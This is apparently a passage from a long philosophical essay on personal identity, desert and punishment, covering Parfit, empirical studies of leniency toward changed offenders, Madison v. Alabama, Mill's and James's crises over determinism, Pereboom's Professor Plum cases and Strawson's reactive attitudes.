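The laureate's critics may say that responsibility has nothing to do with resembling one's younger self. David Shoemaker, an American philosopher, argues that people are responsible for acts because the acts are theirs, and that owning an act is different from being identical to whoever did it. Tierney, Howard and colleagues discuss two of his examples in *How Many of Us are There?* (2014). When two people rob a bank together, both own the robbery, although neither is identical to the pair. A parent who tells a child to break a valuable vase is responsible for the breakage, although the child did it.

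They reply that both cases still depend on identity. The robbery counts as a robber's own act only because he is the same person as someone who took part. The parent is to blame because she is the person who gave the order. This seems right, but it doesn't help the laureate much, since he is the same person as the young man in the brawl, at least in the ordinary sense that Parfit called trivial.

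A more promising way to connect ownership with reductionism is to ask which psychological links make a past act one's own. Mott describes two answers in *Statutes of limitations and personal identity* (2018). Walter Glannon thinks responsibility requires some connectedness, but so little that having less of it doesn't usually make anyone less responsible. On his view the laureate probably deserves as much punishment as he ever did. Andrew Khoury thinks the links that matter are the ones that made up the motives behind the act. On his view a man who has changed his religion, friends and politics may be fully responsible for an old assault if he still has the temper that led to it. The laureate would be responsible only if some of what made him hit the policeman remains.

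Khoury's answer explains better than Parfit's why a change of taste in music doesn't excuse anyone. But it still excuses the cruel old man if he no longer has the motives behind his one bad night.

### Changing to escape punishment

If people deserve less punishment the more they change, a criminal might try to escape punishment by changing quickly. Parfit imagined a man who says that his past self, not he, robbed the bank this morning. Other people could reply, more plausibly, "It was you." Parfit accepted that people have some choice about when to speak of a new self, since there are no fixed rules for when one begins, but he thought others could tell when someone was doing so insincerely.

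This reply deals with people who lie about having changed, but some people really do change fast. Parfit's example was the pleasure-seeking Italian youth who became St Francis. A thief might hide his takings for his brother, then enter a monastery hoping to become a different man, and succeed. If only the amount of change counts, he has escaped responsibility for the theft, as he planned.

Parfit thought that a judge would need to know the nature and cause of a change of character, though he didn't say which causes should count. In the monk's case, he could point out that the thief intended the change. Carrying out an earlier intention is a psychological connection, so the monk is more closely connected with the thief than he seems. But Parfit has to accept that a robber who has an unplanned conversion a week after the robbery immediately deserves less punishment, and that a robber who never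 changes deserves as much at ninety as he did at twenty.

### Answering for the past

The injured policeman may have limped for seventy years. He and his neighbours want someone to answer for the injury, and they can't summon the offender as he was at twenty. If people could disown their past by pointing out how much they had changed, nobody could hold anyone to account for anything done long ago.

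A reductionist can reply that answering for an act is different from deserving to suffer for it. When a company's new directors pay for pollution that an earlier board caused, nobody has to think they deserve to suffer. The laureate can likewise admit what he did, apologise and pay compensation, and he has better reason to do so than anyone else alive. The policeman may still want to hear from the man who hit him, not from a representative. But the laureate is much more than a representative, because he remembers the brawl and can say why it happened.

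Believing that one has changed may even make confessing easier. *Reflecting on Identity-Change Facilitates Confession of Past Misdeeds* (Helgason and Berman, 2022) reports four studies with 3,351 participants. People who reflected on how their identity had changed were more willing to confess to past misdeeds and less inclined to justify them. Telling other people about the change made them even more willing to confess. Helgason and Berman think that people who feel cut off from a past self can admit to an act without fearing that it will count against their present character. The laureate's confession fits this explanation well, although a victim might value a confession less if it was so easy to make.

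### Do people punish changed selves less?

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people judge what someone deserves as Parfit did. Tierney and colleagues recruited 182 people online and had each read one of the two passages from the experiments on patience, which said either that identity changes at graduation or that it stays fixed. Participants then imagined that they had cheated in an exam, either a week or a year ago, and rated how much punishment they would deserve if someone discovered it now, from 1 (none) to 6 (the most their school allowed).

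People who had read that identity changes thought they deserved less punishment for cheating a year ago, but the passage made no difference for cheating a week ago. The researchers had predicted that the effect would depend on the time elapsed, and chance alone would produce so large an interaction less than 1 per cent of the time. But the participants were judging themselves, and a passage about change gave them a convenient excuse.

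In the same paper, 132 people read one of the two passages and then imagined having a root canal in a week or a year. They were less anxious about the more distant operation, but which passage they read made no detectable difference. So a belief that changed what people thought they deserved seems not to have changed their anxiety. This fits an earlier survey described in the paper, in which people imagined surgery that would wipe out their memories, thoughts and personality, followed by painful injections. They overwhelmingly agreed that they would feel the pain. Tierney and colleagues conclude that people have two ideas of the self, one made of psychological traits and the other closer to the living body, and use whichever suits the question. A study of 132 people could easily miss a small effect, but the conclusion would explain why Parfit's arguments about connections might weaken resentment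 more readily than fear.

Mott's five studies, each with 242 to 277 people, asked about somebody else. In the first, a man called John drives home drunk and hits nothing. Police later find a video that identifies him with certainty, after a delay that varied between participants from one day to thirty years. The longer the delay, the less participants agreed that it was right to arrest and punish him. The delay accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in their answers.

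People also saw the later John as less connected with the driver, and this partly explained their leniency. Whether they thought John had a right to stop worrying about arrest was a stronger predictor, with more than three times the weight of connectedness when Mott analysed the answers together. This is unsurprising, though, since people who think a man shouldn't have to worry about punishment would also tend to think that nobody should punish him.

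A second study replaced the police with a friend who finds out and tells John that he should be ashamed. People thought this criticism less appropriate the more years had passed, so worries about old evidence or overworked courts can't be the whole explanation.

In the other three studies, Mott kept the elapsed time the same and varied whether John changed. John shoplifts an mp3 player in his first year of college, and someone discovers the theft four years after he graduates. Some participants read that he began college as a punk with a mohawk and left as a football-playing fraternity member, others read that he changed in the opposite direction, and others read that he stayed the same. People were less inclined to criticise or punish John if he had changed. Mott himself had found it implausible that a new set of friends could affect views about legal punishment.

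In the last study, Mott asked whether John had become a better person, to test whether people were lenient because they assumed he had reformed. Participants thought the punk had improved by becoming an athlete, but their leniency was explained by connectedness, not by this improvement. The test was rough because John got the same low score whether participants thought he had become worse or hadn't changed.

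The studies used minor offences with no victims asking for justice, and Mott warns that people may treat a murder or a rape as defining who someone is. Moral change may also matter more than these stories suggest. *Parole and the moral self*, by Gomez-Lavin and Prinz, reports two experiments in which people were more willing to grant parole to prisoners whose values had changed than to those whose behaviour alone had changed. This supports a link between identity and leniency if values are central to who someone is, but people concerned only with whether the prisoner would offend again could make the same choice.

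### Limitation periods

Parfit thought that fading connectedness was one reason many countries have *statutes of limitations*, laws that stop the state from prosecuting a crime after a fixed number of years. He pointed out that these laws may not cover very serious crimes, which is what his view implies. If connectedness has fallen to 0.1, an assault that deserved two years now deserves ten weeks, which may not be worth a trial, but a murder that deserved thirty years still deserves three.

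Legal writers usually give other reasons for time limits on prosecution. According to Mott, the most common are that old evidence is unreliable, that a deadline makes the police investigate promptly, and that people may have a right to stop fearing prosecution eventually. The US Supreme Court gave these reasons in *United States v. Marion* (1971), and none of them depends on a view of personal identity. A deadline also limits the number of open cases, and some writers add that offenders reform with time or that a distant punishment no longer deters.

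None is very satisfying either. Courts can exclude unreliable evidence without banning every old case, and police already face pressure to solve cases quickly. Mott points out that saying people have a right to be left in peace doesn't explain why they have it. A reductionist could try to explain the right by fading connectedness, but Mott leaves the relation between the two to further research.

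Connectedness fits the details of limitation laws badly. It fades gradually, but the state can prosecute in full until the limitation period ends, and then not at all. In almost every American state, the period also stops running while the suspect is out of state. A man who commits a robbery in Massachusetts and builds a new life in New York can face arrest if he goes back decades later, although he has changed as much in New York as he would have in Boston. For sexual offences against children, Massachusetts doesn't start the period until the victim turns sixteen. These rules make sense as ways to stop people from benefiting by fleeing and to give children time to come forward.

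A man who starts a forty-year sentence at twenty will be as remote from his crime in his last year of prison as a fugitive caught after forty years, although a limitation period could protect only the fugitive. If desert fades, the state would seem to need to review the prisoner's punishment as he changes. ISSEP's *Self-Connectedness and Punishment over Time* (2025) describes a grant to Mott for two studies, with 1,000 participants in all, on how connectedness affects the length of punishment people choose. His pilot study suggested that it matters whether people are looking ahead from a recent crime or back at an old one.

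### *Madison v. Alabama*

John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought that people deserve no punishment for crimes they can't remember. The philosopher Peter Geach called this view "morally repugnant", and Parfit also thought that forgetting a crime isn't enough to stop someone from deserving punishment for it.

The US Supreme Court considered a prisoner's lost memory in *Madison v. Alabama* (2019). Vernon Madison had killed a police officer in 1985, and Alabama had sentenced him to death. In 2015 and 2016 he had strokes that left him with dementia, and his lawyers said he could no longer remember the killing. Under the Court's earlier decisions, the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments protects prisoners who can't rationally understand why the state wants to execute them.

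The Court held, by five votes to three, that forgetting a crime doesn't by itself make an execution unconstitutional. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a person can understand events he doesn't remember, as people today understand the Civil War. But she added that dementia could prevent a prisoner from understanding his punishment just as delusions could, so the Court sent the case back to Alabama to have Madison's condition reassessed. Madison died in prison in 2020.

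The majority assumed, without relying on a theory of personal identity, that the man in the cell was the man who had fired the gun, and asked only what he could understand now. The comparison with the Civil War makes the assumption clear, because people today can understand that war without having fought in it, so understanding an act can't be what makes someone responsible for it. Locke would have objected that Madison knew of the killing only as he might know of someone else's. Parfit would have asked how far Madison's character had changed, which doesn't matter under the Court's test unless the change affects his understanding.

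### The nobleman's promise

Either party to a promise can change. In Parfit's example, a young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self".

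In middle age the husband asks his wife to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise. Normally someone who receives a promise can waive it. If a smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, the friend may ignore his later begging because addiction clouds his judgement, but nothing clouds the husband's judgement. Parfit thought the wife could still regard herself as bound, because she made the promise to the young man she married, and in her eyes he is no longer there to release her.

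Parfit supposed that a promise weakens as the person who made it changes, so the wife's own changes matter too. His example works best if she has stayed much the same, because if she has changed as much as her husband, she has less reason to keep her word to the young man. On the stronger claim that nobody can be bound by the past without a further fact, she owes him nothing and may consent to revoking the document, though it remains in force until she does.

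It also matters who decides which self is corrupted. A young conservative might fear that he will become a socialist, and make his wife promise never to let him give away the land. If at fifty, having seen the peasants go hungry, he asks her to release him, the same reasoning allows her to refuse, but most people would probably want her to agree. Parfit could say that she is still bound to the young man but that the peasants' hunger outweighs her promise. That is reasonable, but it suggests that some of the original story's appeal comes from sympathy for the peasants.

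Experiments suggest the same. Mott describes work by the philosopher Kevin Tobia, who gave people stories of radical change, including a version of the Russian's. Participants agreed more strongly that the man was still the same person when he had changed for the better than for the worse. On average they thought he was the same person either way, so they didn't accept the young man's claim that he would cease to exist. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* (2020), which studied what people think they owe to someone who has changed, also found that continuity of moral character mattered.

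Tobia's result is a problem for the link between identity and punishment. If a reformed criminal seems more like the same person than one who has got worse, we would expect people to want to punish the reformed one more, and Mott thought it would be shocking if they did. Mott suggests that people treat an old crime as an aberration if the criminal later improves, and as a sign of his true character if he later gets worse. The Russian's wife may be judging her husband in a similar way, seeing the generous young man as her real husband and the middle-aged landowner as a worse version of him.

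## John Stuart Mill and William James: two crises over determinism

If prior causes settle everything a person does, they also settle whether he ever becomes a better person. This thought troubled John Stuart Mill, the English utilitarian, and William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, when each was young and depressed. Both recovered, but only Mill went on believing in determinism.

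### Mill's incubus

In his *Autobiography*, Mill dates his breakdown to the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty. His aim in life had been to reform the world, but when he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once, he realised that he wouldn't. This crisis had nothing to do with determinism. He blamed his education, which had taught him to take pleasure in the general good but had also given him a habit of analysis that wore such feelings away.

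Determinism began to trouble Mill when his dejection returned in later years. He wrote that the doctrine, then called "philosophical necessity" when applied to human action, weighed on him "like an incubus", a demon said to sit on sleepers' chests. He felt that science had proved him the helpless slave of earlier circumstances, which had formed his character without his having any say. He often thought what a relief it would be to disbelieve the doctrine. He also thought it would be a blessing if everyone could believe it about other people's characters but not about their own.

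The doctrine alone can't explain Mill's distress, because he already believed it before he became depressed. He had learned from his father that education and experience form people's characters, and as a cheerful young reformer he had good reason to welcome the idea, since it means that better schooling can make better people. The depression may have made the doctrine look worse to him. But he also had a particular reason to be troubled by it, since his whole ideal of life, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), depended on self-formation, the power to shape one's own character.

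### Causation without compulsion

Mill eventually decided that the word "necessity" had misled him. In a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), he argued that determinism means only that someone who knew a person's character and motives thoroughly could predict what that person would do. Being predictable in this way doesn't make people feel unfree. If a woman finds a wallet and her friends are certain she will return it, their certainty doesn't make her feel forced to, and she might be insulted if they doubted her.

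Mill thought people feel threatened by determinism because they imagine that a cause drags its effect along. He followed David Hume in thinking that causation is only one thing invariably and unconditionally following another. He added that the word "necessary" suggests something nobody can prevent. A man with no food will die whatever else is done for him, but a man who swallows poison may live if a doctor gives him an antidote. Both deaths would have causes, but Mill would call only the first necessary. He thought motives are like the poison because another motive can nearly always counteract them.

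Mill's main opponents were followers of the social reformer Robert Owen, who taught that circumstances form a man's character and that he has no part in it. Mill replied that the man's own desire to change is one of those circumstances. Other people shaped his character by such means as sending him to a certain school or giving him certain companions, not by will alone, and he can use the same means on himself. A drinker, for example, can move away from the tavern.

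An Owenite would answer that the desire to change also comes from causes outside the man's control. Mill agreed, and said it usually comes from experience, such as suffering the consequences of one's character or coming to admire someone. But he argued that only a man who wants to change can feel discouraged by the thought that he can't, and that this desire is already one of the causes that could change him.

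This last argument is the best part of Mill's solution, and it doesn't depend on Hume. Even if causes do force their effects, the drinker's wish is among the causes, so what Mill called fatalism, the view that the man will go on drinking whatever he tries, is false. Mill's point about invariable sequence offers less comfort. If events a century ago guaranteed that a man would die a drunkard, learning that they hadn't compelled him would hardly console him.

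Mill's solution also leaves a good deal to luck. Suppose two brothers drink, and only one of them is at home when a neighbour dies from drinking. He is horrified and wants to stop, while his brother never thinks of stopping. Mill can encourage the first brother but cannot help the second. Mill also accepted that people who try to change themselves and fail are, to that extent, not free.

Mill concluded that the inspiring part of the doctrine of free will is the conviction that people have real power over their own characters, and determinism leaves that power intact. On this account, he had valued that power all along, like a man who learns that his relic is a fake and realises that he had treasured it because of his grandmother. But Mill may instead have wanted to be the ultimate author of his character and settled for being one of its causes, and we can't tell from his own report which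 is true.

Mill wrote that determinism stopped discouraging him altogether once he understood it properly. He no longer had to think one doctrine true and its opposite morally beneficial, which he had found a heavy burden for a reformer of opinions. But he also credited Wordsworth's poems with bringing him out of his depression, so his new understanding of determinism may not fully explain his relief.

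### James's resolution

In the spring of 1870, James was twenty-eight and lived with his parents in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He had a medical degree but no job, and he had a bad back and weak eyes. A year earlier he had written to a friend that no movement of the will happens except as the result of physical laws. That spring he read the French philosopher Charles Renouvier, who defined free will as sustaining a thought because one chooses to when one might have other thoughts.

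An essay in The New York Review of Books quotes the diary entry that James wrote the next day, 30 April. He saw no reason why Renouvier's definition of free will had to describe an illusion, and he decided to assume until the next year that free will was not one. "My first act of free will shall be to believe in free will," he wrote. He planned to spend the rest of the year avoiding speculation, reading books that favoured the belief, and building up habits by acting.

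James didn't claim to have found out that determinism was false. He stopped arguing the question and decided to believe in free will for a trial period. He kept to the idea long after the trial ended, and The Information Philosopher's *Relations of Belief and Will* reproduces a passage on psychology in which he repeated it.

Biographers have usually presented James's resolution to believe in free will as the cure for a terror that he described in 1902 as if it had happened to a Frenchman. He had remembered an epileptic patient in an asylum and felt that he could end up the same way. The New York Review of Books essay points out that nobody knows when this happened, and that it may have been after James read Renouvier. James went through another period of anxiety and despair in 1872. The essay concludes that Renouvier's idea neither caused his breakdown nor cured it.

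James gave the idea some credit. In November 1872 he thanked Renouvier for giving him his first intelligible conception of freedom. A few months later he told his father that his spirits had improved, and he credited Wordsworth as well as Renouvier's defence of free will. But his father wrote that giving up the notion that all mental disorder has a physical basis had helped him most. Someone who thinks his gloom is a disease of the nerves may believe he can only wait. Like Mill, James felt better once he believed that his own efforts could make a difference. He had also just started teaching at Harvard, and he called the appointment a godsend.

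James could have had that belief without giving up determinism. Renouvier's definition has two parts, and Mill would have accepted the first, that people sustain a thought because they choose to. Only the second part, that they might have had other thoughts given exactly the same past, conflicts with determinism.

### The argument from regret

James was no longer in crisis when he explained why Mill's kind of solution didn't satisfy him, in *The Dilemma of Determinism*, an 1884 address to Harvard divinity students. He called compatibilism *soft determinism* and dismissed it as a "quagmire of evasion". He agreed that people are often free in the sense of acting without external constraint, but he cared about whether anything could ever have gone otherwise.

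James thought that no observation could settle whether determinism is true. He asked his audience to imagine him walking home down Divinity Avenue, then time running back and him taking Oxford Street instead, with everything else the same. A determinist has to say that one of these walks was always impossible, but nobody looking at the two could tell which. So James asked what determinism would imply if true.

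He used a recent murder in Brockton, Massachusetts. A man who was bored with his wife took her to a deserted place and shot her four times. As she lay on the ground, she asked whether he had done it by accident. He told her he had, and crushed her skull with a rock. James argued as follows:

1. We regret the murder. In calling it bad, we mean that something else ought to have happened instead.
2. If determinism is true, nothing else could have happened. What ought to be was impossible.
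3. It makes no sense to regret the murder alone, since the rest of the world made it inevitable. We should regret the whole world that contains it, which is pessimism.
4. We could avoid pessimism by giving up regret and trusting that the murder served some greater good. But then our regret was a mistake, and the mistake was inevitable too. The world still had to contain something that ought not to be there.
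5. The only way to call both the murder and the regret good is to say that the world exists to deepen our awareness of good and evil, and that both of them do this.

James called this last view *subjectivism*. He admitted that, in theory, it was more rational than pessimism for a determinist, but he couldn't accept it, because it makes his horror at the murder a sufficient reason for the murder to happen. He also thought it would make people passive or reckless, like a young preacher he had heard say he was willing to sin like King David if he could repent like David. Rather than accept pessimism or subjectivism, James gave up determinism.

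The argument is weakest at the third step. A family whose house burns down because of faulty wiring can regret the fire without regretting the entire history of the world, even if that history made the fire inevitable. James partly saw this. In a footnote he welcomed as an ally anyone who finds some parts of the world bad and is still content with the rest, because they have stopped judging the universe as a single whole. But a determinist can also judge the parts separately, since determinism doesn't imply that the universe has a character which the murder expresses.

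James is more persuasive about self-condemnation. He asked what sense there could be in condemning ourselves unless the right way had been open to us. Mill could answer that the painful experience of our own faults is what makes us want to change. That shows remorse is useful, but people who feel remorse also believe they could have acted otherwise, and Mill can't say this belief is true in the sense James cared about.

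It's not clear that James can give him everything he wants either. James deliberately described the alternative to determinism as "chance", and admitted that it was a word of impotence. If the Brockton murder happened by chance, it might not have happened, so it makes sense to wish that it hadn't. But chance gives the murderer no more control over what he did than determinism does. James replied that a choice looks like chance only from outside, and that the person making it experiences a decision. That is true, but people would have the same experience if determinism were true.

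### Reasonable or wishful?

James kept his attitude to regret and changed the belief that threatened it. The man with the relic would be doing the same if he rejected the laboratory's report because he loved the bone, and that would be wishful thinking. But no laboratory test has established determinism, and James's defence depends on this difference. He thought that determinists also go beyond the evidence. They want the world to be orderly, and he saw no reason why a wish for uniformity should count for more than a wish for the world to make moral sense.

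James later defended this way of forming beliefs more generally. The British philosopher William Clifford had held that people should not hold any belief on a question that reason leaves open. As the overview *William James* explains, James replied in "The Will to Believe" (1897) that under certain conditions people may let their passions decide such questions.

Bromhall (2018) reports Richard Gale's charge that James's case against determinism is "a skein of question-begging rhetorical definitions", and that James used emotive language and common intuitions about regret in place of argument. The charge is fair against the first step of James's argument from regret. If "this ought not to have happened" already means that something else could have happened, a determinist will reject that meaning.

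A critic can also say that the two wishes don't deserve equal weight, because expecting uniformity has helped people predict eclipses and cure diseases, while expecting the world to make moral sense has no such record. James could fairly reply that successful predictions don't show that every human choice was inevitable. But if the evidence leaves the matter open, the obvious response is to suspend judgement, and James could have done that while still acting as if his choices were open. In December 1872 he gave his brother Robertson similar advice about depression, telling him to act as if the good were the law of being, even when he couldn't believe it, because the belief would come in time.

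James's 1870 resolution was reasonable as a practical measure, because he needed to act and set a date to reconsider. His 1884 argument gives people a reason to hope that determinism is false, but very little reason to believe it. He ended the address with a joke that if everything was fated, he and his audience may have been fated to go on believing in liberty. In that case he would not be to blame for the belief, but it would still be false.

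### Determinism as a relief

Others have found determinism comforting. Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, believed that everything follows necessarily from the nature of God. In his *Ethics* he wrote that understanding this teaches people not to hate, mock or be angry with anyone. He thought people hate someone more when they imagine that the person acted freely. He also observed that grief over a loss eases once people see that nothing could have prevented it.

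Albert Einstein, in a short statement of his beliefs from around 1930, said he didn't believe in free will in the philosophical sense. He cited a remark he attributed to Schopenhauer, that a man can do what he wants but can't choose what he wants. He wrote that it had inspired him since his youth, consoled him in hardship and made him more tolerant, and that it eased the sense of responsibility that can so easily paralyse people. Mill had used the same word for the effect determinism had on him.

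Mill's wish that people could believe in determinism only about others partly explains why the doctrine comforted Spinoza but troubled Mill and James. Spinoza was mostly thinking about other people's wrongs and about losses already suffered, where it can help to think that nothing else was possible. Mill and James were thinking about what they themselves might still become. But Einstein found determinism a relief about his own conduct too. Perhaps the effect depends on what is troubling a person. Someone who fears he will never amount to anything may feel condemned by the idea that he couldn't have done otherwise, while someone worn out by responsibility may find it a relief.

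Neither Spinoza nor Einstein described being angrier before he became a determinist, so their reports are weaker evidence of a change than Mill's. They also don't answer James's objection. James accepted that some people manage to give up regret, and said that this kind of optimism had been the grace of some deeply religious people, but he objected to what giving up regret would commit him to. Someone could stop hating the Brockton murderer, as Spinoza recommended, and still wish with all his heart that the woman had lived.

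## Derk Pereboom's case against desert and the future of blame

Spinoza thought that people who understood why others act as they do would stop hating them. Derk Pereboom, a philosopher at Cornell University, largely agrees. In *Free Will, Love, and Anger* (2009), he argues that nobody deserves blame or praise in the basic sense. Unlike Spinoza, he takes no position on whether determinism is true, because he thinks people would be no more deserving if chance played a part in what they do. He also thinks people could live good, and perhaps better, lives without believing in basic desert.

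### Professor Plum's four murders

Compatibilists disagree about how an act must come from a person before he can deserve blame for it, so Pereboom tells a story that satisfies all their main proposals at once. Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* summarizes the story, in which Professor Plum decides to kill White for his own advantage. The decision is in character, because Plum is often selfish. His desire to kill her isn't irresistible, and he wants to act on it. He would have decided against killing her if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He also understands moral reasons and usually follows them when he has little to lose.

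Pereboom gives four accounts of how Plum reached his decision. In all four, his reasoning and what happens in his brain as he reasons are the same.

1. **The button.** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by radio. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He wouldn't have done so otherwise.
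2. **The programme.** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, intending him to make this decision.
3. **The upbringing.** Plum's community trained him to reason selfishly, and finished before he was able to resist.
4. **The ordinary world.** Plum had a normal upbringing and nobody has manipulated him. But determinism is true, so the past and the laws of nature made his decision inevitable.

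Pereboom expects most people to agree that Plum doesn't deserve blame when the neuroscientists press the button. If so, he argues, Plum doesn't deserve it when they programme him either, because it can't matter whether they did their work a few seconds before the murder or forty years before. It also can't matter whether scientists with computers or neighbours with strict methods shaped Plum's reasoning, since Plum had no control over either.

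In the ordinary world, nobody set out to make Plum selfish. To show that this makes no difference, Pereboom imagines a machine, formed by accident, that does to Plum exactly what the scientists did. He thinks Plum would be just as blameless. He concludes that the best explanation for Plum's blamelessness in these cases is that causes beyond Plum's control settled his decision, which is equally true in the ordinary world.

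In an earlier version of the story, the scientists controlled Plum moment by moment instead of pressing a button. Critics, among them Demetriou (2010) in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, thought that a man under that sort of control might not be acting at all. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, compares the button to a bad smell, which can make people judge others more harshly even though the judgement is still theirs. In his example, the scientists give Plum 15 "egoistic strength units", the least that will make him decide on murder. If Plum had just heard that a good journal had accepted his paper, he would have needed 16 and would not have killed White. The desire the button gives him is therefore not irresistible.

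William James objected to determinism because it means that nothing could have gone otherwise. Pereboom doesn't think blame depends on being able to do otherwise. He imagines a man, Joe, who is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction and would refrain only if he paid close attention to the moral reasons against it. Without Joe's knowledge, someone has put a device in his brain that would detect this attention and make him cheat anyway. Joe never gives morality much thought, so he cheats and the device does nothing. He would have cheated either way, but he still seems blameworthy because the decision came from him. Pereboom objects to blaming Plum because Plum's decision ultimately came from outside him.

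### Looking for a difference

Many compatibilists reply that Plum is blameless in some of the stories and blameworthy in others, so they have to explain the difference. Some say that other people's deliberate manipulation excuses Plum. Pereboom answers them by replacing the scientists with a machine that has no designer, but this may make his argument less convincing. If a freak electrical storm made Plum more selfish, the effect would be much like a foul mood, and most people still blame someone who commits murder in a foul mood. People may excuse Plum in the button story partly because they can blame the scientists instead.

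John Martin Fischer, a leading compatibilist, thinks that Plum isn't responsible if the scientists press the button but can be if they programmed him at birth. He thinks people are responsible only for acts that come from a way of reasoning they have made their own. If Plum was programmed at birth, he has had a lifetime to do that, but the button changes his reasoning in an instant. Pereboom replies that if a brief outside influence stopped reasoning from being someone's own, people would hardly ever be responsible, since disappointing news and bad smells affect their reasoning all the time.

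More recently, Buckareff has argued in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that the scientists' interference becomes part of the process that produces Plum's decision, so Plum isn't exercising agency at all. If he is right, the button story can't show that someone who meets the compatibilists' conditions might still be blameless. Pereboom could start from the man programmed at birth instead, but fewer people may feel sure that this man is blameless.

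Eddy Nahmias suggested another difference. People may assume that if Plum had been kinder, the scientists would have increased the dose, whereas in the ordinary world a kinder Plum might have spared White. Pereboom deals with this by stipulating that the equipment can't produce more than 15 units. This solves the problem, but it also shows how much people's reactions can depend on details they fill in themselves.

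### Starting from the ordinary Plum

Michael McKenna, another compatibilist, accepts that there is no relevant difference between the stories but argues in the opposite direction. He starts with the ordinary Plum, who he thinks isn't clearly blameless. If the stories don't differ in any relevant way, the manipulated Plum isn't clearly blameless either. A compatibilist who is sure that the ordinary Plum deserves blame can go further and say that the manipulated Plum does too.

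Pereboom replies that there are two ways to be unsure whether the ordinary Plum is responsible. Someone may have decided that the question can't be settled and stopped thinking about it, or may still be looking for something that would settle it. Pereboom thinks only the second attitude is reasonable at the start. A person who is still looking can learn something from the button case, so McKenna can't assume that the uncertainty will remain and carry over to the other stories.

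This is a good answer to someone who is unsure, but it doesn't show which story should guide our judgement of the others. An undecided person might find the button so artificial that she trusts her judgement of ordinary murderers more. Pereboom admits his argument is "not rationally coercive". He hopes to persuade undecided people, and he doesn't call a compatibilist irrational for blaming Plum in all four stories. That is a modest claim for an argument meant to overturn the justification for resentment, and most of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey were compatibilists.

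### Why chance doesn't restore desert

Pereboom thinks the problem raised by Plum's story would remain even if determinism were false. Suppose a nurse has to decide whether to report a mistake that could get her fired. Her conscience and self-interest motivate her equally, and she reports it. On one libertarian view, her motives influenced the decision but left the odds at about even. Earlier events therefore didn't settle what she would do. Since this view allows only earlier events to influence the decision, nothing settled it, and so she didn't settle it either. Pereboom calls this the *disappearing agent* objection.

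The libertarian Mark Balaguer calls such choices "torn decisions" and thinks the nurse controls them because she is the one who just chooses. Pereboom replies that her feeling of choosing, which James also relied on, doesn't show that she has this control.

Other libertarians say that the nurse herself causes the decision, and that nothing causes her to do so. Pereboom agrees that this power would give her the control that desert requires, but thinks it fits badly with physics. Suppose the laws of physics give a certain kind of bodily movement a 32 per cent chance of happening. Over a very large number of cases, it will almost certainly happen about 32 per cent of the time. If free agents decided each case, it would be a wild coincidence for their choices to match that figure.

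A libertarian could say that the 32 per cent describes people's own inclinations, much as an insurer can predict how many drivers will speed without forcing any of them to. But unlike the insurer's prediction, which is based on watching drivers, Pereboom's figure comes from laws that would apply to the atoms in the nurse's body whether or not she had any special power, so it is hard to see what the power adds.

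### Parfit on deserving to suffer

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit took a side in the dispute over desert and determinism, which he had left open in *Reasons and Persons*. Nayfeld, in *Faut-il mériter de souffrir pour être puni*, quotes his statement that he believed "very strongly" that no one could ever deserve to suffer. This argument doesn't depend on his view of personal identity. He took it from Immanuel Kant, who had used it to reach the opposite conclusion:

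1. If our acts are merely events in time, they are either causally inevitable or partly random, and in neither case could we deserve to suffer for them.
2. Kant was sure that wrongdoers can deserve to suffer. He concluded that our acts are not merely events in time, and that we have a kind of freedom outside time.
3. Parfit thought that our acts are merely events in time. He concluded that nobody can deserve to suffer.

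Compatibilists reject the first step, which Kant and Parfit both accepted. Pereboom's stories about Plum offer a reason to accept it, so they usefully supplement Parfit's argument.

In a passage that Philosophy News reprints, Parfit writes that people can be morally responsible, but not "in any way that could make them deserve to suffer". He thought an act can be wrong even if it was inevitable, as long as the person would have acted differently if he had chosen to. He also thought people can be indignant about wrongdoing and want a wrongdoer to understand what he did, although understanding it will hurt. He compared this to wanting someone to grieve when a person they love has died, which we can want without thinking they deserve the pain. But he thought we should not wish the wrongdoer ill.

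Parfit also claimed that punishment can be fair. In *Parfit on Free Will, Desert, and the Fairness of Punishment* (2016), the philosopher Saul Smilansky argues that Parfit can't consistently say this. Parfit could compare a fine to a parking charge, which can be fair to a driver who knew the price, even though nobody thinks she deserves to suffer. The comparison works less well for prison. Even if a man knew he risked ten years in a cell, the state needs a strong reason to make him suffer if he doesn't deserve it.

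### Strawson on giving up resentment

If nobody deserves blame, people have a reason to stop resenting each other, provided that resentment depends on desert and they can stop. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson doubted that any theory about causes could have this effect. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he pointed out how much people care about each other's intentions towards them. A man who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you as much as one who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the second man. Strawson called feelings such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness *reactive attitudes*.

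People let go of resentment for two kinds of reason. Sometimes they learn that the person who hurt them was pushed, or didn't know what he was doing. They stop resenting the injury but still expect goodwill from him. At other times they learn that he is a small child or severely deranged, and stop seeing him as someone to resent. They then take what Strawson called the *objective attitude*, in which they see a person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. Strawson wrote that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, you can fight him but you can't quarrel with him. He contrasted this attitude with the *participant attitude* of ordinary relationships.

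Determinism doesn't make either kind of reason apply to everyone, because it doesn't imply that nobody ever means harm and can't imply that everyone is abnormal. Strawson considered whether determinism could still give people a reason to take the objective attitude to everyone. He thought they couldn't take it, because their commitment to ordinary relationships goes too deep for a theory to remove. He also thought determinism would give them no reason to. If they could choose, they would have to weigh what human life would gain and lose, and whether determinism is true would not affect that choice.

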